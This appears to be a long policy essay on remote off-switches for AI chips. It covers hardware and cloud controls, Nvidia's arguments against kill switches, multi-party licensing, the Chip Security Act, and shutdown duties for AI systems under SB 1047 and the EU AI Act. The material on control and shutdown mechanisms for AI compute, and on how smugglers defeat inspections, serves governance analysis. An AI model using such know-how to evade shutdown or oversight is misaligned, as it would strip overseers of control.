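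Refusing a network connection could restrict a chip holder's sales of AI services abroad, because foreign customers have to reach the data centre. The holder could still use the chips for research, military work or domestic customers.

Hardware controls work better here because the check is built into the chip and stays with it wherever it goes. This helps mainly with chips that have left the authority's reach, and only if the chip resists attack. When a cooperative company holds the chips, cloud controls can cut off access sooner and with less risk to other users. Microsoft, for example, withdrew some services from one customer.

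Control through hardware also has the worst failures. A cloud company that suspends the wrong customer can restore the account, and the customer may be able to rent from a competitor in the meantime. Network failures can be more dangerous when users have no alternative, as Ukraine's drone crews found in October 2026. A fault in a chip licensing system could stop chips in many companies and countries at once, including those in private data centres that no outside failure would otherwise affect.

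The three are stronger when they work together. Fleet Intelligence could reveal that chips had gone missing from a neocloud, and the threat of losing future supplies would give the neocloud a reason to guard the rest. This would make diversion riskier for a company that would sell the chips to a smuggler. But once the chips have reached a private data centre abroad, only a control inside them could still stop them from working.

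## Who holds the switch and what can go wrong

If every AI chip contained an off-switch, most of the people subject to it would be law-abiding customers. They would have to trust the authority controlling the switch to use it fairly and to keep anyone else from using it. How much trust this takes depends on who the authority is and what the customers have agreed to.

### From an owner's lock to a hidden backdoor

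An owner who locks a stolen phone chose to have the lock, decides when to use it and can undo it. The thief never agreed to the lock but has no right to the phone.

When an employer manages its staff's laptops, the staff no longer control the remote lock. Few people object, because the employer owns the laptops. The bigger change is that one administrator can lock or erase thousands of machines, and so can anyone who takes over the administrator's account.

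A lender locks something that the borrower already uses and hopes to keep. The two want different things when a payment is late, so the contract matters. Fenix's customers in Uganda knew in advance what would switch off their power and what would bring it back. Consent means less when people can't do without the product. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), Britain's energy companies wanted a remote off-switch in the smart meters planned for the country's homes so that they could move customers who didn't pay to prepaid electricity without getting court orders. The court process gave customers a chance to object, and a remote switch can remove that kind of protection by making it easier to disable something.

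A maker that disables a product after selling it goes further, because the buyer has usually paid in full. The maker also decides whether the buyer has broken a rule that the buyer may never have read. This seems to have happened to some American households in November 2024, when their solar inverters, which turn the current from solar panels into the kind that homes use, stopped working. The inverters contained hardware and software from Deye, a Chinese company, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*. Deye said that it had not controlled them remotely. By its account, its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and a failed check had automatically triggered a message on the screen. Deye doesn't sell inverters in the United States, and its contracts forbid distributors to sell models there that lack a US safety certificate.

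Other accounts are less favourable to Deye. Just Security states that a Chinese manufacturer remotely disabled inverters across the country. Deye told heise online that only a few inverters had shown the message, all of them in the United States, but BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports cases in the other two countries as well. BornCity also reports that inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, the check depended on something outside the inverter, and Deye's distinction between remote control and an automatic check makes little practical difference, since the inverters stopped because of a rule Deye wrote.

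Region locking would similarly disable AI chips that someone had taken to a country where their maker didn't allow their sale. The people harmed might not be the ones who broke the rules. In the inverter case, the distributors had broken them, but the households lost the use of their equipment. Deye said it couldn't provide support in a country where it had no sales. Sol-Ark, the American company whose name appeared on the screens, said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the owners replacements at a reduced price.

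When a government acts through a maker, the holder may have done nothing wrong and has no contract with the government. The October 2026 speed limit on Starlink terminals in Ukraine would be an example, if the White House did ask for it. Most proposals for AI chips would also have a government act through the maker. A law can require notice, reasons and a right of appeal, so government control isn't always worse for the holder than a maker's control. But a government can also find new uses for a switch that people accepted for another purpose. Britain planned to send commands to its smart meters through a single government centre. In *Who controls the off switch?*, Anderson and Fuloria (2010) pointed out that a future government could use this system to cut off power to families who missed an energy-saving target, though they saw no immediate threat of this.

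Holders who don't know about a hidden backdoor can't consent to it, prepare for it, challenge it in court or buy something else. According to TechCentral, Reuters reported in 2025 that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. The lack of documentation shows that buyers hadn't been told about the radios, but not what the radios were for. DW knows of no case in which anyone used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

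A publicly documented off-switch in an AI chip would not be a backdoor, even if the chip's buyers disliked it. People arguing about chips often confuse the two.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese in August 2025, about a week after a Chinese regulator had summoned the company over its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. It was therefore addressing American lawmakers who wanted more control over its products and Chinese customers who feared that such control already existed. Its argument has five premises:

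1. A kill switch creates a single point of failure.
2. Attackers will find it and use it.
3. A flaw in hardware is permanent, whereas a company can patch software.
4. Kill switches would reduce trust in American technology.
5. Phone locks are not a precedent, because the user controls them.

Nvidia illustrates the danger by listing uses of its GPUs, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. This is a fair argument against putting a switch in every GPU, but most published designs are for high-end data-centre chips.

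### A single point of failure

The fullest study of this danger concerns electricity meters. When Anderson and Fuloria wrote it, energy companies in Europe and North America were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters with remote off-switches, and Britain alone had 47 million meters to replace. In the worst case they considered, an attacker takes over the central control system, cuts off every home and locks the company out of its own meters. Electricians then have to restore the supply house by house, leaving some homes without power for weeks, and people die. The scenario was a prediction, so it can't show how likely such an attack is, but it shows how much damage one command could do when the same authority controls millions of devices.

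An emergency button on each meter would let households turn the power back on. Anderson and Fuloria rejected this as a full solution because people could also use it to avoid paying. Similarly, any override that let an honest data centre turn its AI chips back on would also work for a smuggler.

They suggested several other protections:

- The meter could give the customer 14 days' notice before switching to prepayment, so that an attack would become obvious before it took effect. Two weeks' notice on an AI chip would cost little if smuggling took months to discover, but it would be far too slow for an emergency.
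- The regulator could approve changes of control through equipment that normally handles only a few thousand a day. At 4,000 a day, an attacker would need nearly three years to take over the four million meters of one large company. A rescue through the same equipment would be just as slow unless the regulator could raise the limit.
- A backup key, which stays offline in a vault, could override the usual key if someone stole it.
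- The company could use a weaker measure. During a shortage, for example, it could raise a household's price tenfold for two hours instead of cutting the household off.

Backup authorities add another risk. If a second energy company can take over meters when an attacker steals the first company's key, an attacker who steals the second company's key can take them over too. To prevent this, Anderson and Fuloria proposed requiring two parties to act together, such as two companies, or one company and the regulator.

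The flexHEG proposal would do the same for AI chips: an operating licence could need approval from all of a group of governments, or from a majority. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. However, requiring more signatures makes a launch harder but a chip shutdown easier, because a chip stops when too few governments approve its licence.

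Suppose *n* governments each hold a signing key and a licence needs *k* signatures. Then any *n* − *k* + 1 governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign, and a thief needs *k* keys to issue licences.

| Signatures needed | Governments that must refuse in order to stop the chips | Keys a thief must steal to issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | All 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | Any 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | Any 1 | 5 |

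A unanimous rule would give each of the five governments its own kill switch. It would also fail more often than a majority rule. If each government independently failed to sign on 1% of days, a unanimous system would have no valid new licence on about one day in 20, while a system that needed three signatures would fail on about one day in 100,000. In practice the failures wouldn't be independent, because a war or a fault in shared software could affect several governments at once, but a majority rule would still be much more reliable.

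Splitting the authority among several parties is a good reply to the claim that a kill switch must have a single point of failure, but it is not yet a working system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of control by several parties and rates the idea "speculative". Nobody has settled who would choose the signers or what would happen when one of them didn't respond. Which buyers felt safer would also depend on who the signers were, since five allied governments might reassure a buyer in the Netherlands but probably not one in China.

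### Attackers who take over the controls

The March 11, 2026 attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, is better evidence that attackers will use a remote switch if they can reach it. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirms that the attack disrupted the company worldwide. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers abused Microsoft Intune, the service Stryker used to manage its devices, and wiped data from thousands of them. The attack temporarily disrupted manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and materially affected the company's earnings for the quarter. Britain's National Health Service had to set up an interim ordering system.

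An Iran-backed group called Handala claimed responsibility, but Insurance Journal's *Stryker Remains Offline After Cyberattack Linked to Iran Group* (2026) reported that in the first days nobody had confirmed who was behind the attack. The attackers' identity matters little to the argument about off-switches. They didn't need a flaw in each laptop or phone, because the company already had a tool for erasing all of them.

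Intune is optional software under the customer's control, the kind of tool Nvidia contrasts with a kill switch. The attack on Stryker supports Nvidia's warning about central controls but weakens its claim that a customer's own software is a safe alternative. Two differences still favour Nvidia's side. An attacker who takes over one company's management service reaches only that company's devices, while one who takes over a licensing authority for AI chips would reach many companies' chips. Stryker also restored its systems and was fully operational by the time it reported the attack's effect on its earnings, but a chip authority might be unable to recover if an attacker destroyed every copy of its signing keys.

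Nvidia's own example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let the government decrypt them with a key split between two agencies, so that neither could listen in alone. Nvidia writes that researchers found fundamental flaws that malicious parties could have exploited. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published in 1994, instead let the phone's user keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The chip sold poorly, and the government gave up on it.

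The Clipper Chip is thus a weaker precedent for outsiders hijacking a government's access than Nvidia suggests. It is a good precedent for users defeating a control built into their hardware, and for customers refusing to buy such hardware. The comparison is also limited because the Clipper Chip exposed what people said. An attacker could use an off-switch for sabotage or extortion, but not for spying if all the switch could do was stop machines.

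Supporters of chip controls reply that openness and narrow powers would reduce the danger. The Clipper Chip's encryption method was secret, but for smart meters Anderson and Fuloria recommended publishing both the design and the test plan so that as many people as possible could look for mistakes. For AI chips, Petrie requires that nobody be able to use the security blocks to stop legitimate work, leak data or alter results. Petrie also suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the published design, which would give buyers some assurance that the factory had added nothing else.

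The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the US bill on smuggled chips, argues for the narrowest powers. It says that a location check would be public, would run under the owner's control and could not slow the chip or reveal what it was computing. It agrees with Nvidia that chips should have no kill switches and says that the bill prohibits them, but the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as *requiring* them. Either way, its case for location checks does not support an off-switch.

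Publishing a design helps people find flaws, but it doesn't protect a signing key from theft. Part of that risk already exists, since a thief with a chipmaker's firmware key could sign an update that disabled chips. At present, though, the owner of a data centre can refuse to install an update. An operating licence would remove that protection, because the chips would stop working even if the owner did nothing.

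### Flaws that stay in the chip

Nvidia calls a kill switch in hardware a "permanent flaw". This is true of Petrie's security blocks, where nobody could change a stolen key, but an update could change the key for a licence check in firmware.

Nvidia also mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor hardware that became public in 2018, as problems that governments and companies dealt with quickly. Companies did so largely by changing software, which made computers somewhat slower. So a hardware flaw can sometimes be repaired, although nobody can count on that in advance.

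If the authority can update a lock to correct mistakes, it can also change what the lock restricts, and a stolen update key could turn a narrow control into a broad one. Building the lock into the circuits prevents this but makes any mistake permanent. Petrie's suggestion of using several kinds of block on each chip reduces the harm from any one mistake that lets a chip's holder get past a block. It would help less with a mistake that wrongly stopped chips, since a fault in one kind of block might be enough to spoil the chip's work.

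### Whether phone locks are a precedent

Nvidia is right that an owner's lock on a phone differs from a government's lock on a customer's chip. The phone's owner can turn off Find My before selling the phone, and Apple can't lock it over a missed payment or a new foreign policy.

But phones are the most favourable example for Nvidia. Lenders lock solar systems and cars while borrowers are using them, and makers of machine tools control whether a buyer can restart a machine after moving it. In these cases, as with Deye's inverters, the user doesn't control the lock. These examples refute the claim that nobody sells products with such locks, but they don't fully answer Nvidia's point about consent, because the borrower accepts the lock in return for a loan and the factory can buy a machine from another maker. If a law required a lock on all advanced AI chips, customers would gain nothing from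 it and might have no alternative.

### China and the H20

Nvidia's warning about trust is the easiest to test, because China acted on its suspicions while Nvidia was still denying that any switch existed. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip the company sold in China under US export rules. These included the risk that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported.

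As evidence, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's remote shutdown technology was already mature, according to TRT World (2025). Advocates who say that the technology "already exists" go further than the published proposals, which claim only that the components exist, and may have made it easier for China to accuse Nvidia of using it.

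Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. But Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

Sales stayed low for a year, even after the United States offered a more powerful chip, the H200. President Trump cleared it for sale to China in December 2025, and the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that the number shipped was "trivial". That August, China began to admit H200s for ByteDance and Tencent case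 by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of the chips each company could buy under its US licence had to stay outside mainland China. In September, Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, still described the shipments as small.

Nvidia's AI chip sales to China then rose, but on November 17, 2026 the company told investors that it had sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips and was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the sales came in Nvidia's latest quarter and that the company left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast. Nvidia did not say why it had stopped or whether it would resume, according to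 The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so fear of a kill switch does not explain all of this. An accusation against Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers whether or not officials believe it. The rule that kept most H200s abroad fits both motives, since it stopped the mainland from depending on American chips and left more of the market there to domestic ones. Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion worth of chips when both governments let them, so they seem to have been less worried than the regulator, or more in need of chips.

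The dispute partly supports Nvidia's premise. If an unproven accusation can prompt official warnings, a real off-switch under American control would give China a much stronger reason to keep the chips out. But it also shows that refusing to build a switch doesn't secure trust. Nvidia had refused publicly and in Chinese, and its sales still depended on two governments.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the present export controls damage trust too. When the United States can't tell which chips smugglers will divert, it restricts sales to whole regions, and buyers there look for other suppliers. Better checks would let the United States sell more to countries it trusts. This is a reasonable case for location checks in friendly countries, but it is harder to make for an off-switch, because buyers who might later lose the use of their chips may still look elsewhere.

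### Europe and the political objection

European governments have had similar worries, even though they are US allies. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the US government sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. A few weeks before the AP report, the company had promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise is useful to customers, but it can't guarantee that Microsoft would win or that service would continue during the case. The restrictions on Ukraine's Starlink terminals in October 2026 gave Europeans a more serious example, because soldiers were relying on the service.

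Europe has the same concern about China. According to DW, 61% of Europe's imported inverters came from China in 2024, and a few Chinese makers have supplied hardware for more than 220 gigawatts of European solar capacity. Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council told DW that control of about 10 gigawatts would be enough to seriously disrupt the grid. The council represents European competitors of the Chinese companies, so it has an interest in the warning, but 10 gigawatts is less than a twentieth of the capacity that uses those companies' hardware.

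The United States has reacted similarly as a buyer. Its communications regulator has added foreign-made power inverters to its "Covered List" of equipment it considers a security risk, as SunSpec's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance* explains. The listing applies to inverters from every foreign country, including allies. The US government can therefore hardly expect those countries to rely on chips that it can turn off.

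These worries fit the view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the main objection to remote disabling is political, not technical. That view may understate the technical problems, which are serious. Still, better engineering could make a switch harder for thieves and smugglers to abuse, but it would not reassure a country that feared the power to disable its chips. A switch that worked perfectly would worry that country more. Sharing the power among several governments is the only proposal that addresses this fear directly, but a country outside the group would still have little reason to accept it.

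## Laws that require the capability

A buyer who distrusts off-switches can look for a chip without one, unless the law makes every manufacturer include it. As of December 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union had such a law for AI chips, but legislators had passed or proposed three related duties:

- *A duty to build in a means of disabling.* Two US states imposed this on phone makers in 2014.
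- *A duty to build in a means of checking.* The Chip Security Act would require a way to tell whether someone has diverted an exported AI chip.
- *A duty to be able to stop one's own AI system.* This appears in the EU's AI Act and in a California bill that the governor vetoed.

Only the duty to build in a means of disabling gives anyone a way to stop a device that somebody else is holding.

### Phone laws that left the owner in charge

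Minnesota passed the first such law in May 2014. It required new smartphones made from July 2015 onwards and sold in the state to come with anti-theft functions or be able to download them, at no cost to the buyer. The law left the details largely to the phone makers, and an owner who needed to download the functions but never did had no protection.

California's law, SB 962, which Governor Jerry Brown signed that August, was much more specific. New phones needed a lock that could make their "essential features" (calls, text messages, web browsing and apps) unusable to an unauthorised person. The law excluded 911 calls, government emergency alerts and calls to an emergency number the owner had chosen in advance, so a locked phone could still handle those. The lock also had to survive a factory reset and stop anyone but an authorised user from reactivating the phone on a network. Apple had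 been selling phones with a similar lock for almost a year, so the law mostly made an existing feature compulsory.

The law required the lock to work "once initiated and successfully communicated to the smartphone". A phone maker could therefore comply by providing a stop command, even if the command could not reach a phone that a thief kept offline.

SB 962 gave most of the control to an "authorized user", normally the owner. The phone had to prompt this user to turn on the lock during setup, but the user could refuse or turn it off later. Only the user, or someone the user had chosen for the task, could turn it off. The lock also had to be reversible, so that an owner who got the phone back could use it again.

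The law was less clear about who could trigger the lock. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill partly for this reason and warned that the police might use the lock too. Under SB 962, a government agency that uses the lock to interrupt someone's phone service must follow a separate California rule, which generally requires a court order except in an emergency that threatens lives. California adopted that rule in 2013, after San Francisco's BART rail system cut off mobile service in some stations to hamper a protest.

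A shop that knowingly sold a phone without the lock faced a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. When hackers defeated the lock, the sale could count as a violation only if the shop already knew that nobody could fix the flaw. The law was meant to stop ordinary thieves and did not require an unbreakable lock.

SB 962 is a precedent for a law requiring that a product can be disabled remotely. But a law against chip smuggling could not let owners opt out, as SB 962 does, because smugglers would do so. SB 962's limit on government use would be easier to copy. Congress could require a court order before an authority refused to renew a chip's operating licence, though the chip would keep running while the court decided.

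### The evidence of chip smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. In Senate testimony on December 3, 2026, he said that, "regretfully", he did believe it was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He did not accuse a particular customer. Several senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought Nvidia chips. Huang stated in written testimony that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, but that recent media reports had raised further questions and Nvidia was still investigating.

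The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), an editorial in favour of the bill, describes two criminal cases that the US Justice Department announced in March 2026. In one, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers containing restricted GPUs to buyers in China. One of the accused co-founded the American server maker Super Micro, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In the other, prosecutors accused three people, one Chinese and two American, of planning to smuggle 600 restricted Nvidia chips to China. The chips were worth $170 million, or about $283,000 each, which is closer to the price of a server with eight GPUs than of a single GPU. The 600 "chips" may therefore have been servers containing several thousand chips in total.

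These are allegations, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found, so they can't show how many chips reach China in total. But they suggest how smugglers avoid detection. In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to transfer labels to other machines. An inspector who counted servers and read the labels might have found nothing wrong. A dummy server could not have produced a reply signed with the secret key of a real chip, so this case supports electronic checks over simple inspections.

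### How Foster's idea became a location check

In early May 2025, Bill Foster told Reuters that he initially planned a bill directing regulators to write two sets of rules. One would require a way to track exported chips, and the other would prevent chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The start-up rule would have required a built-in means of disabling chips and, unlike the phone laws, would have put the government in charge.

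The bill that followed later that month did not require this. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House with Foster as a co-sponsor. It would have given the US Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Companies with an export licence would have had to tell the department if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

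Foster's start-up rule survived in a weaker form. The bill directed the Commerce Department to study further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include slowing or disabling them. The department would then have had to require any measures it judged appropriate, so it could have ordered chipmakers to build in an off-switch without another vote in Congress.

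Later drafts soon removed that possibility. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced a clause on kill switches. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an August draft, kept the clause but no longer included the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. In June 2026 Huizenga offered another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the annual defence bill. The table compares the versions.

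| | May 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Location verification | A reliable way to tell whether someone has diverted them |
| Deadline after the bill becomes law | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Required | Required | The Commerce Department may require them |
| Study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips | Yes | No | No |
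| Further measures after a study | The department must require those it finds appropriate | The department must require those it identifies | The department may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Nothing in the bill directs the department to require them | Nothing in the bill directs the department to require them |

The reporting duty weakened during 2026. In the committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, the department's final rule had to include a reporting requirement, but in the June version it "may include" one.

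### Whether the bill requires disabling

The June 2026 text requires a "chip security mechanism", which a chip could have without an off-switch. The text gives three examples: periodic inspections of the data centre, regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all of its chips, and a location check that times a chip's replies to a trusted server. The Commerce Department could also accept other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip. An off-switch alone would not meet any of these conditions, because it doesn't tell anyone where the chip is.

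Nothing in the bill may be read as directing the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area, like the region locking that Brass and Aarne describe. The bill also may not be read as directing the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

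This wording does not ban kill switches. After two years the department would have to study improvements, including any method it considered appropriate for preventing the unauthorised use of chips, and it could then require the ones it chose. Another clause preserves the department's other powers to enforce export controls. A future administration that wanted a kill switch could try to rely on these provisions, but a chipmaker could argue in court that Congress had considered kill switches and deliberately chosen not to require them.

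The bill also has gaps as an anti-smuggling measure. It applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so chips already in foreign data centres would not need a mechanism unless they moved again. Chips inside the United States are exempt. A smuggler who bought servers from an American customer and shipped them secretly would be unlikely to add a location check, so the check would help only if the manufacturer had already built it into chips for the domestic market.

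Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so a data centre could predict them and move evidence before the inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department could fix this by making unannounced visits, which the word "periodic" allows.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade body, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

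The bill's supporters had claimed since May 2025 that the necessary technology existed. In November 2026 Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him, while discussing technical questions, that the company could implement the safeguards. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm his account.

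Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than a private remark. The company now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use it, so tracking the chips of cooperative customers is almost certainly feasible. The association's claim that the technology is untested is better supported, because nobody has published a large trial of location checks on customers who were trying to falsify the results.

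The objection is also weaker against the bill than against tracking in general. The bill would let the department accept inspections or a company's signed statement instead of an electronic check, so it could still rely on people visiting data centres if electronic tracking didn't work. The June 2026 text would also require the department to first recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective, and to analyse the costs.

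This flexibility makes it hard to predict what the bill would cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is little compared with the $170 million of chips in one alleged plot, but ten people could not inspect many data centres themselves. The office expected that providing information would cost some companies only a small amount. It did not estimate what chipmakers would spend on tracking, because the law that governs its estimates doesn't count the conditions of an export licence as a new burden on business.

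### From a committee vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment, which Bloomberg Government reported had given the effort new urgency.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law that Congress almost always passes. In July, lawmakers moved to include it and two other chip export measures, and China's government called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In mid-November, the bill was still one of three chip bills that might go into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to Newsroom America.

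On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts to* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act is one of three chip measures in the bill and, citing Bloomberg, that the measures were not yet law but Congress was on track to pass them within days.

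Shepardson and Freifeld connect the sudden progress to the attention to Huang and Megaspeed. Huang had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang has denied sharing sensitive information. Congress therefore seems to have acted because of smuggling cases and a scandal rather than new evidence that tracking works.

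The requirement would take time to reach chips even if the bill became law at the end of December 2026. The June 2026 timetable would then give the department until late July 2027 to recommend mechanisms, until late September to propose rules and until the end of 2027 to require the mechanisms. The study of improvements would be due at the end of 2028, and chips might not need the improvements until the end of 2030. The department could act before these deadlines.

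### The operating licences that Foster plans to propose

Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he intended to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, Newsroom America reports. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip could not connect until the licence was verified. The bill would return to his May 2025 proposal and go well beyond the Chip Security Act.

The law's effect on smuggled chips would depend largely on where the licence was checked. If the chip checked its own licence and refused to work without one, the law would require something like the designs by Petrie or RAND, and it could affect a smuggled chip unless the holder defeated the check. If a cloud company or network checked the licence before letting the chip connect, the law would create an allowlist, which would not affect chips on a smuggler's private network.

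Foster's account of Nvidia's private view doesn't show that operating licences are feasible, because Nvidia's representatives were talking about tracking. The company already does that, but nobody has published a test of an AI chip that stops working when its licence expires. Nvidia also opposes kill switches on principle, so it would probably fight an operating-licence bill harder than it has fought tracking.

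Such a bill would also need safeguards that the Chip Security Act does not, because a licence check that failed by mistake would stop an honest customer's data centre. If a location check fails by mistake, the customer may have to answer questions from the Commerce Department, but the chips keep working. SB 962 required the lock on a phone to be reversible and exempted emergency calls. A licence law would need similar protections, such as a quick appeal or an exemption for hospitals.

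### Duties to be able to stop one's own AI system

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with AI models instead of chips. It mainly covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to describe in a written safety plan when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

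An early version of the bill worried developers who publish their models' weights, because nobody can stop copies that other people have downloaded. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it to make clear that the shutdown duty covered only models still under the developer's control. The amendment made the requirement possible to meet, but a shutdown would leave the downloaded copies running.

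Newsom's main stated reason for the veto was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not give the shutdown requirement as a reason. SB 53, the law on advanced AI that he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to have a shutdown capability.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers *high-risk* AI systems, including some used to choose job applicants or run critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, where appropriate, halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The safe state matters because stopping can be dangerous. If an AI system runs the pumps at a waterworks, for example, the operators need to be able to take over when they stop it. The rules for high-risk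 systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

Both measures give the stop function to the organisation that runs the AI system. This protects the operator against a system that behaves badly, much as Nvidia's Sentry does, but doesn't protect anyone else against an operator who wants to keep the system running.

Suppose an American developer trains a model on 50,000 chips in its own data centre. If the model starts behaving dangerously, the developer can end the program. Now suppose smugglers divert 5,000 chips to another country, where a company uses them to train a different model. The American developer's shutdown procedure doesn't work on those chips. The foreign company may be able to shut down its model too, but its own staff decide whether to do so. A California court would also struggle to enforce an order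 against a company with no people or property in the United States.

The EU's rules have the same limit. The EU can enforce them against a foreign company that sells an AI system in Europe, because it can bar the company from that market, but not against one that uses smuggled chips for its own research. The AI Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a foreign army's system even if that system came within the EU's jurisdiction.

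One part of SB 1047 would have let someone other than the developer stop a model from being trained or run. It applied to operators of computing clusters that could perform at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have needed the ability to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models. The operator could have stopped an unwilling customer because it holds the chips. This would have required no new hardware, but it would not have reached chips outside the operator's data centre.
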